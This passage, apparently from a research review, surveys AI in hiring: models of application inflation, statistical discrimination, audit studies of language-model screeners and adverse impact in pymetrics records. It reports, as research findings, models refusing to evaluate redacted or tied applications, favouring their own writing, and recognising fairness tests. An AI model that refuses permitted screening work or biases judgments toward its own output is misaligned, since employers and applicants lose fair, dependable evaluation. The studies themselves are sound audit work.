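where $(r-x)_+$ is the amount of inflation and $c$ rises from zero at an increasing rate. Getting the job is worth 1 to every applicant. The employer announces a rule that sets the chance of being hired for each combination of $z$ and $r$, and it commits to that rule before applicants choose their reports. Qian and Yu judge rules by social welfare, which is the value of the hires minus what applicants spend on inflation.

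If $c$ squares its input, an applicant will inflate by at most $\theta$, since inflating further would cost more than the job is worth. The highest report an applicant will produce is therefore $x+\theta$, so an employer that sets a bar selects on that sum. The table compares two applicants with identical records, one with latent quality 1 and one with 0, when manipulation ability is spread evenly over different ranges.

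| Range of manipulation ability | Bar | Applicant with $x=1$ passes | Applicant with $x=0$ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 to 101 | 101 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 to 11 | 7 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 to 101 | 52 | 50% | 49% |

A tool that helps all applicants equally does no harm here, because the employer can raise the passing score by the same amount. The harm comes from differences in how well applicants can polish their applications. When those differences are much larger than the differences in their underlying quality, passing mostly shows that someone is good at polishing.

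Qian and Yu prove that no rule avoids this, even one that offers several bars with different chances of being hired. Suppose two applicants have the same record, but one is a better worker, with latent quality higher by 1, and the other is a better polisher, with manipulation ability higher by 10. Low reports are easier for the better worker, and high reports are easier for the better polisher. At the report where their costs are equal, each bears a cost of $c(1/10)$, or 0.01 with squared costs. The better polisher can match any higher report at lower cost, so no rule can make the better worker's chance of being hired more than one percentage point higher. As manipulation ability spreads out, most pairs of applicants come to resemble this one. The gain from using reports shrinks towards zero, and the best rule converges to hiring on observable quality alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic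 feature collapse".

Frankel and Kartik had already reached the same conclusion for rules that add up weighted scores. The new theorem covers every rule, but it describes a limit. Qian and Yu also prove that convergence to that limit can be arbitrarily slow, so an employer can't infer from the theorem that reports are already useless.

### What a second track can add

As long as dispersion is finite, reports can still help with applicants whom a records-only rule would reject. Qian and Yu's dual-track rule admits applicants with strong records directly, without a report. Some applicants with weaker records may submit a report and qualify if they meet a high standard. The employer slightly raises the cutoff for direct admission to make room for them.

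The report track works because manipulation ability has an upper limit. If it ranges from 1 to 11, nobody with latent quality below 0.75 can reach a bar of 11.75, however good they are at polishing. If latent quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 0.3% of the group will pass, but their average latent quality is 0.92. Qian and Yu prove that, under some extra regularity conditions, a well-designed rule of this kind captures the leading part of the gain reports can add, which is proportional to one divided by the dispersion. With squared costs, a single bar is enough. With some other cost functions, the employer does better by also offering lower bars that give a smaller chance of being hired.

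The employer needs to know that upper limit, which is hard while the tools keep changing. If everyone's manipulation ability rises by 1 and the bar stays at 11.75, the share who pass rises to 7.5% and their average latent quality falls to 0.61. If manipulation ability has no upper limit, the leading gain is zero.

One of Qian and Yu's numerical examples gives a sense of scale. Observable and latent quality are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a hire is worth $z+4x$, and half of the applicants can be hired. Inflating a report costs $(r-x)^2/(2\theta^2)$, with $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1. In the middle row of the table, everyone on the report track faces the same bar, set to maximize social welfare.

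| Rule | Average value of a hire | Applicants' costs per hire | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable quality alone | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Two tracks, one bar | 3.13 | 0.30 | 2.83 |
| Employer sees both qualities | 3.52 | 0 | 3.52 |

If manipulation ability ranges from 0.5 to 10 instead, the best single bar raises the average value of a hire by less than 0.01.

### Costs that change no hire

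In the middle row of that table, the employer gains 0.38 per hire and applicants spend 0.30 to produce that gain. An employer that ignores applicants' costs would use reports even when those costs exceed its gain.

An employer may also keep a requirement that gains it nothing. Suppose it hires everyone above a cutoff in observable quality, but also makes them complete an elaborate assignment. As AI improves everyone's manipulation ability, the employer can keep raising the assignment's standard, and the same people will still meet it. Qian and Yu construct a case in which each successful applicant spends almost the full value of the job on getting it. Dropping the assignment would change neither who is hired nor how well off the employer is, so the employer has no reason to drop it.

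Real applicants can walk away, so some of the burden of a demanding application falls on the employer. A later version of *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment by Hardy and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview evaluated by an AI cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, and the drop was concentrated among women and the most qualified applicants. In another test, 75% of applicants dropped out when applying required a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. Qian and Yu's model leaves out this loss of applicants because it assumes that everyone values the job equally and has no other offers.

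Applicants who face a separate test at each employer have to spend time and effort on every one. The Chinese regions of Sichuan and Chongqing have explored recognising each other's assessments of general professional skills, according to 北京青年报's *求职测评层层加码，招聘岂能变成“漫长闯关”* (2026), a newspaper commentary. Like pymetrics' reuse of game results, this would save applicants time but make a bad result more harmful.

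### Whether AI helps weaker applicants most

Qian and Yu assume that, among people with the same record, the ability to manipulate an application is unrelated to latent quality. They give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery.

Some evidence suggests a negative relationship. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that when the marketplace Freelancer.com introduced an AI writing tool, the workers whose writing had been worst improved their cover letters most. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* describes a similar pattern in other research, where AI raised weaker letters to an average level and added little to strong ones. Neither result tests the assumption directly, because someone who writes badly may be excellent at the job, and because the assumption concerns only people with the same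 record.

If weaker workers do gain more, the sum $x+\theta$ becomes even less informative. In the extreme case, each extra point of latent quality reduces manipulation ability by one point, so everyone can reach the same score. Favouring plain applications doesn't help the employer, because anyone can easily submit a plainer one. The case for relying on records is therefore stronger than under the original assumption.

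That case is weaker if good workers are also good at producing reports, because a report can then stay informative however widely manipulation ability varies. This is most plausible where the job itself involves AI. According to Qiu and colleagues, Google is piloting interviews in which software engineers repair a broken codebase with an AI assistant and interviewers assess how well they direct and check the assistant. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI help can raise or lower an evaluator's error rate, depending on how it changes experts' applications compared with everyone else's. But part of manipulation ability may be unrelated to skill, since AI evaluators favour text from certain models (*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, 2026).

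### Falling back on experience

*Can Labor Markets Function in the Age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, wider use of AI adds noise to application materials, makes applying easier and makes proper evaluation harder. Applicants don't choose how much to inflate their materials. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) gives a detailed summary in Chinese.

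A firm with one vacancy sees whether each applicant has experience and receives a noisy signal $m$ from the application. It estimates suitability as

$$\kappa m + (1-\kappa)\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average for people with that level of experience and $\kappa$ is the weight the application deserves. More noise means a lower $\kappa$. Say the average is 0.5 for experienced applicants and −0.5 for inexperienced ones. A newcomer with an excellent application ($m=1.5$) competes with an experienced applicant whose application is mediocre ($m=0$). At $\kappa=0.8$ the newcomer leads by 1.1 to 0.1. At $\kappa=0.2$ the newcomer trails by −0.1 to 0.4, although neither application has changed.

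On average, inexperienced applicants who would suit the job lose most from this shift, while suitable applicants with experience lose less. Unsuitable applicants can gain because the firm now gives less weight to the evidence against them.

The firm must also decide whom to evaluate fully before hiring. If evaluation costs 3 and a suitable hire is worth 10 to the firm, it will evaluate only people with at least a 30% chance of being suitable. If the job is also worth 5 to the person who gets it, evaluation is worthwhile for society from 20%, so the firm ignores people between 20% and 30% whom society would benefit from evaluating. If evaluation costs 6, that range widens to between 40% and 60%. When applications carry almost no information, each person's estimated chance is close to the average for their experience group. The firm may then stop evaluating suitable newcomers, or stop evaluating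 anyone. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that these failures become almost certain in their model under particular conditions, but this result does not forecast actual rejection rates.

A cheap intermediate assessment, such as a work sample or a short structured interview, can bring some of the excluded people back into consideration. For example, if a newcomer has a 25% chance of being suitable, and 80% of suitable people pass the test but only 20% of others do, passing raises the estimate to 57%, well above the firm's threshold. If no better applicant is available, the firm gains from using the test as long as it costs less than 0.95, just under a third of the price of a full evaluation. However, the test must be hard for AI to complete on the applicant's behalf, and judging by the dropout figures, even a test that is cheap for the firm may drive away good applicants.

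### When beliefs about a group sustain a gap

In these models, people's suitability for the job is fixed before they apply. In Coate and Loury's (1993) *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, people decide whether to acquire the skills based on how they expect employers to treat them.

Suppose groups A and B have the same abilities. A job is worth 10 to everyone, and the cost of qualifying for it is spread evenly from 0 to 10 within each group. Employers see each applicant's group and a test result. Qualified people get a clear pass 30% of the time and an unclear result 70% of the time. Unqualified people get a clear fail 60% of the time and an unclear result 40% of the time. A qualified hire earns the employer 1, and an unqualified hire loses the employer 1.

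If employers hire A applicants with unclear results, every qualified member of A gets a job, and so do 40% of the unqualified. Qualifying raises the chance of a job by 60 percentage points, which is worth 6, so 60% of A qualify. As a result, 72% of the A applicants with unclear results are qualified, and hiring everyone in that group is profitable.

If employers reject B applicants with unclear results, qualifying raises an applicant's chance of a job from zero to 30%. That increase is worth 3, so only 30% of B applicants qualify. Of the B applicants with unclear results, 43% are qualified, and employers do better by rejecting them than by hiring them.

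Both situations are equilibria. Employers hire 76% of A and 9% of B, and their beliefs about each group are correct. A predictor trained on these records would accept an unclear result from A but not from B, and its predictions would be accurate. Removing the group label might not help if schools or addresses reveal the group. Spence had already noted that groups with equal abilities can reach different equilibria when employers judge each group by its own record.

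Better data wouldn't close the gap. If an employer hired a few B applicants with unclear results as an experiment, it would find that 43% were qualified, as the predictor estimated. If all employers hired such applicants and B's members expected this to last, 60% of them would qualify and the policy would cover its costs. But an employer acting alone would lose money on those hires, because it has little effect on whether people qualify.

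A rule that requires equal hiring rates may not close the gap either. If B is a small share of applicants and employers must hire 76% of B as well, they would have to accept some people who clearly failed, which gives members of B less reason to qualify. Starting from 30%, the qualified share of B would rise to 40% and then stop. Coate and Loury show that such policies can eliminate a stereotype in some circumstances and confirm it in others.

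### Selecting on credentials and gaps between groups

A filter that stops using reports and ranks on records can widen gaps between groups even if it doesn't use group membership. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of A but only 30% of B have experience in the job. In both groups, 60% of experienced people and 40% of inexperienced people are suitable, and there are jobs for 45% of all applicants. If applications showed exactly who was suitable, the employer would hire 48% of A and 42% of B, an impact ratio of 0.88. If applications showed nothing about suitability, the employer would hire everyone with experience, and the ratio would be 0.50.

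Reports don't always favour the group with weaker records, because they can disadvantage people who have less time or poorer tools. The AI interview in Hardy and colleagues' experiment deterred women in particular. Dropping a report requirement can therefore widen or narrow a gap between groups, depending on which groups have stronger records and which can produce reports more easily.

Different employers might judge an applicant's work sample differently, but they all see the same work history. If they all rely on that history instead, they will tend to reject the same people, even if no two employers share a vendor. The people they reject then gain no experience, so their records are no stronger the next time they apply. A researcher who sends out pairs of applications that differ only in the name would miss the resulting gap between people with strong and weak work histories, because both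 applications in a pair list the same history.

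## Tests with invented applications

In a paired-application test, researchers submit applications that are identical except for one trait, usually signalled by a name, and compare the responses. Real applicants of different races often differ in other ways, such as where they live and which schools they attended, so a gap in their success can have many causes. In a paired test, the researchers write both applications, so only the changed trait or chance can explain a gap.

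### The human baseline

Researchers first used the method on human recruiters. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send four pairs of applications to every vacancy. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A computer assigned sex, age, schooling and work history at random.

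Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Kline and colleagues estimated a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other traits. The impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, but a gap this large is very unlikely to occur by chance in so many applications.

The results varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back than younger ones.

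These applications went through whatever software the companies used and through their recruiters. The racial gap varied little between the outside vendors that run companies' hiring websites, and Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms probably don't explain why some companies discriminate more than others. The evidence is indirect, because the vendor that runs a company's website may not supply its filter. The researchers chose passing answers for any personality test or similar assessment an employer required, so the experiment couldn't show how such tests affect applicants who might fail. The experiment ran from 2019 to 2021, before today's language models existed. Bommasani and colleagues later used the data as a human benchmark for systemic rejection.

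### The same test on fourteen language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models the same questions about invented job candidates. The models came from eight developers and were released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers took 6,006 postings for entry-level US jobs at similar companies and built four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. They gave the models the company, job title, location and date of each posting but no description of the work, so the models had little to compare a candidate with.

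If both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair reveals nothing about which name the model favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs with different answers. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", and $c$ is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443. The statistic is therefore about 186, and the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues say this is larger than the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. But the figure in Kline and colleagues' published article is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are about equal.

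None of the thirteen models released from 2024 on significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap. The gender test covered thirteen models, with 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5 favoured men, ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two showed no significant gap. The table lists the models for which Gao and colleagues discuss both the race and gender results.

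| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

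Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training, and only one of the models dates from 2023. Release date also can't be the whole explanation, because Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, yet the gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points for the first and an insignificant 0.16 for the second.

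The gap also understates how often a name matters. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15%. Its 3.01-point gap implies that the Black-named candidate was favored in roughly 2,180 of those and the White-named candidate in 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the group averages, but in each pair a candidate would have received a different answer under another name.

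### Why the direction of bias differs between studies

An earlier study found a strong preference for White names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which score a résumé by its similarity to the job description. They added names to 554 résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. They tested each model on nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names were favored over Black men's names in every test.

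These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. Each statistically significant gap counts once, whatever its size, so the 85.1% can't be compared with Gao and colleagues' 2.12 points. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses the data, points out that the published results also average over individual job descriptions. Such an average can hide a few jobs with very large gaps.

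The choice of names mattered even more. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they switched to equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the original result may therefore be a penalty for rare names. Such a penalty would still hurt Black applicants if their names are rarer on average, but it would also hurt White applicants with unusual names. An employer would look for a different remedy in that case.

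The two studies also used different kinds of model for different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models and selected the top of a ranking, while Gao and colleagues asked chatbots about one candidate at a time. Embedding models measure similarity and don't answer questions, so training that makes a chatbot careful about race may not affect them.

An experiment on charitable aid had suggested that this last difference could reverse the result. The same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one by one, but penalised some minority groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the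 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the yes-or-no gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

A null result is informative only to the extent that the test could have detected a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to some rankings, and they reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. For hiring, they collected enough extra ranking data to rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity experiment, but they couldn't rule one out for lending or triage. So for recent models, switching from ratings to rankings probably doesn't create a large racial penalty in hiring, at least with their twelve base résumés and a short prompt.

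### Ties and the order of candidates

In some of these rankings, the four applications were identical except for the names, and the models tied them every time. These ties are weak evidence of fairness, because the models also tied all the applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. Employers rarely compare four copies of one résumé, so the ties are also little guide to how the models treat real applicants. For their main results, Vohra and Ravikiran used groups of applications that also differed in quality, and only 2% of answers then described a bias test.

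In those mixed rankings, the first candidate on the list gained an average of 0.11 places. In standard units, this was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings (0.094 against 0.049), though the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it is larger. A researcher who always lists the White-named candidate first could mistake an order effect for a racial one.

Small samples create a similar risk. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their prompts, the gap between Black and White names seemed to reverse, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the experiment. On the same applications, an apparent difference of 0.32 rating points shrank to 0.01.

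A ban on ties can have an even larger effect. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models pairs of Australian résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests. When the models had to pick a winner, they selected minority résumés only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, as would happen if minority résumés won 28% of comparisons and lost 72%. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs, and the disparity disappeared. When ties were banned, most models picked whichever candidate came first, and they selected résumés with a neutral activities section more often than those that signalled any background, including an Anglo one.

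Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious because it doesn't measure a stable preference between groups. But an employer with ten interview slots can't leave two hundred applicants tied. If its software ranks them by forced comparisons, whatever breaks the ties will determine who gets an interview. Randomising the order would remove the advantage of coming first, but not a preference for certain kinds of content. A test should therefore use the same rule for ties as the employer does.

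### Whether the score tracks qualifications

A filter that picks applicants at random has no name effect, but it doesn't select for qualifications either. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models choose the better-qualified candidate. They started from 186 real job descriptions and used AI to write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, so they knew which candidate was better. The models could pick either candidate or decline to choose.

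When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on which AI had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% to 50%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most models exceeded 95%. For the typical model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Whether a refusal harms anyone depends on the employer, which may pass the application to a person or reject it.

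Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on résumés that real people had posted online. Two real applicants also often have different strengths, with neither clearly better, and this design doesn't test how models weigh those strengths.

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models equally qualified candidates with different names or affiliations. For software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose 99% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B declined only 18% of the time. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for models released from 2024 on. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training meant to reduce bias has overcorrected, but didn't test this.

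*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used a similar method for 14 jobs in India. Its 210 résumés had known qualifications, and four open-weight models judged them in six ways, including yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100 and rankings. Missing qualifications affected scores much more than yes-or-no decisions. For a software job, removing three required skills lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

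The same score can mean different things in different models. For each model, Roy and colleagues calculated the score that best separated the candidates it shortlisted from those it rejected. That score was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switches between them without changing its threshold could therefore change who advances, even if both models rank the candidates in the same order.

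Order mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from the other two experiments. All four models were more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Since the direction of the effect varies, an employer can't correct it with a fixed rule. The employer would have to test its own model, or run each comparison in both orders and check that the results agree.

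### Caste, gender in Japan and signals other than names

Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special constitutional protection, with other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but individual scores sometimes diverged sharply. Removing two qualifications from one résumé lowered its score from GPT-OSS-120B from 85 to 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, but only to 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other cases went the opposite way. Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so they show that scores can be unstable, not that the models discriminate by caste.

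Women hold about 11% of management posts in Japan, but language models tend to favour them when scoring Japanese résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and tested each with twelve male and twelve female first names. Four of five models gave significantly higher scores to résumés with female names. The average difference was 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

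Instructing the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender barely changed the average gap. In Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without a significant gap at the start, the gap became significant. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions of the résumés. It also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications.

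Real résumés contain clues to a candidate's background besides the name. Chen and Xiao removed names from their test résumés, gave every candidate the same language skills and asked the models to guess each candidate's background from the rest. The models were right 76% of the time. They were always right when the text was explicit, but when the clues were faint, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. The guesses had little visible effect on evaluations, and any common difference between Anglo and minority candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted every candidate, so their yes-or-no decisions couldn't reveal a disparity. Removing names therefore doesn't hide a candidate's background from a model, though the model won't necessarily use what it infers.

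Employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup have automated this kind of test. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used AI to write 100 base applications and add signals of gender, age, disability, language or place of residence. An embedding model then ranked the applications for five jobs. The changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the team's tolerances, but some candidates moved enough in the ranking to produce a borderline warning. One borderline result on ranking quality came from the neutral version, which had no demographic signal. The company has a commercial interest in such tools, and five jobs are too few to show that a product is unbiased. Still, the experiment shows why the choice of measure matters, since a small change in score can move someone many places when scores are close together.

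### Which model wrote the application

Researchers can also keep the candidate the same and change whether a person or a language model wrote the résumé. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had seven language models write their own versions, and then had the models compare versions. The major models favoured their own writing over a human's, with a bias of 67% to 82% on a measure where zero means no preference, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

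The researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on shortlists. Candidates who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

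DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own writing to that of other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference. Xu and colleagues' large figures come mostly from comparisons of AI text with human text, and they matter less as more applicants use AI.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* covers the case in which every candidate uses AI to write the cover letter. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them also served as evaluators. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the average advantage or disadvantage of a writing model ranged from +0.45 to −0.53 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The evaluators mainly rewarded letters whose content closely matched the job advertisement. Most also had some preference for their own letters, but Claude Haiku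 4.5 had essentially none.

In the worst case, all 25 stronger candidates for a job used the least favoured writer, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and all 25 weaker ones used one of the most favoured, DeepSeek V3.2. Even when everyone used the same writer, roughly two of the stronger candidates lost their place in the top half, because scores are noisy and the two groups overlap. The difference in writers caused another 1.8 to lose theirs, on average. In a real applicant pool, strong and weak candidates would each use a mixture of models, so the effect would normally be smaller.

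In the same experiment, the nine evaluators came from four developers but ranked the candidates very similarly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.91, where 1 means identical order. If this holds in practice, monoculture could arise even when employers buy different models, because those models would still reject mostly the same people. The figure probably overstates the agreement that matters, which is agreement about applicants near a cutoff, because the researchers deliberately mixed stronger and weaker candidates, who are easier to rank consistently.

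### From one changed name to a real applicant pool

A paired-application test identifies the effect of one signal when everything else is equal. A language-model test measures this effect for one version of a model, one prompt and one set of invented candidates. Kline and colleagues describe their design as a measure of disparate treatment. An impact ratio measures the combined effect of the filter and the people who apply, and it can show a disadvantage for a group when a paired test shows an advantage.

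Suppose a filter ignores names but advances 60% of applicants with unbroken employment and 20% of those with a career break. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 80% of the men and 50% of the women have unbroken employment.

| | Unbroken employment | Career break | Total advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 480 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 520 | 52% |
| Women | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 | 40% |

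The impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.52, or 0.77, and with this many applicants the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But changing a woman's name to a man's would never change the result, so a paired-application test would find no effect. Neither the ratio nor the test shows whether career breaks are relevant to the job.

A filter can also discriminate directly and still have a perfect impact ratio. Suppose it advances 60% of men with unbroken employment and 20% of men with a break, but only 52% and 12% of women with the same histories. If 90% of the women and 70% of the men in the pool have unbroken employment, 48% of each group advances. The ratio is 1, although every woman's chance would be eight percentage points higher under a man's name.

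A name effect also matters more when a smaller share of applicants can pass. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the filter takes one point off for certain names. At a cutoff that half of the other applicants pass, 46% of those with the penalised names pass, a ratio of 0.92. At a cutoff that only 1% of the others pass, about 0.75% of them do, a ratio of 0.76. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the models answered yes for 56% of applications. A job with thousands of applicants and a few interview slots is much more selective, so a test in which most applications get a yes can miss a disparity that the same model would produce there.

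Commercial filters add steps that tests on language models alone leave out. A vendor may remove names, apply knock-out questions first, or combine the language model's score with a skills test. These steps can remove a bias or introduce one. Field experiments such as Kline and colleagues' include them, but the researcher can't tell whether a gap comes from the software or from a recruiter. The invented applicants also never reach an interview. Tests on language models alone end before a recruiter sees the output, so they don't show how recruiters respond to it, and recruiters sometimes follow biased recommendations.

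Invented applicants also don't take jobs, so the tests can't show how one employer's decision affects another's. At the contact rates in Kline and colleagues' experiment, 7.3% of Black applicants to ten employers would hear from none of them if the employers decided independently, but 77.0% would if all ten used one filter that made the same decision about an applicant every time. A paired-application test would give the same result in both cases.

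## Records of a deployed filter: four million applications screened by one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics records of 3,372,132 people who sent 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A pymetrics model scored every application. Unlike the invented applicants used to test how employers react to a name, these are real people, and some applied for several jobs, so researchers can follow them through a job search.

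About half the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The jobs ranged from moving goods by hand, which received 12.7% of applications, to director posts. Hiring was international, and the most common home city was London.

### From games to a recommendation

Twelve of pymetrics' games were the same for every position. In one, players popped balloons, which was meant to show how much risk they tolerated. Others measured traits such as trust, altruism and planning ability. A model built from the game results of current employees in the role then scored each applicant, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Because pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, different models often scored the same results.

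In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) said it adjusted every model to comply with the EEOC's rules. It also said it kept checking models in use because the mix of applicants can change the outcome. An audit the company paid for had confirmed such adjustments in seven models.

The researchers could see each application's date, position, employer and score, and the applicant's race and sex if the applicant had stated them. They couldn't see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

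### Adverse impact, pooled and by position

Pymetrics' own researchers had found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, but they reported only aggregate results. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap when they pooled all the applications. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
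|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

The tests covered only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so the 10.6% is a share of 772 positions, not of all 1,746. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

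To match the rate of the most recommended group at those positions, pymetrics would have had to recommend another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants, a gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points. The two shortfalls add up to the 40,000 applications in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also gives a figure of nearly 40,000, but that is the number of applications Black applicants sent to the 82 positions.

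### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose the filter advances 80 of 100 White applicants and 180 of 300 Black applicants for job A, and 120 of 300 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for job B.

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 120 of 300 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
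| Pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Black applicants advance at a lower rate in both jobs but at a higher rate overall, because three-quarters of them applied to the job where most applicants advance. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An auditor can avoid it by comparing the groups within each job and then averaging the results, which gives 0.75 here. Bommasani and colleagues' average across positions is 0.84 for Black applicants, lower than the pooled 0.90 but still above the four-fifths threshold.

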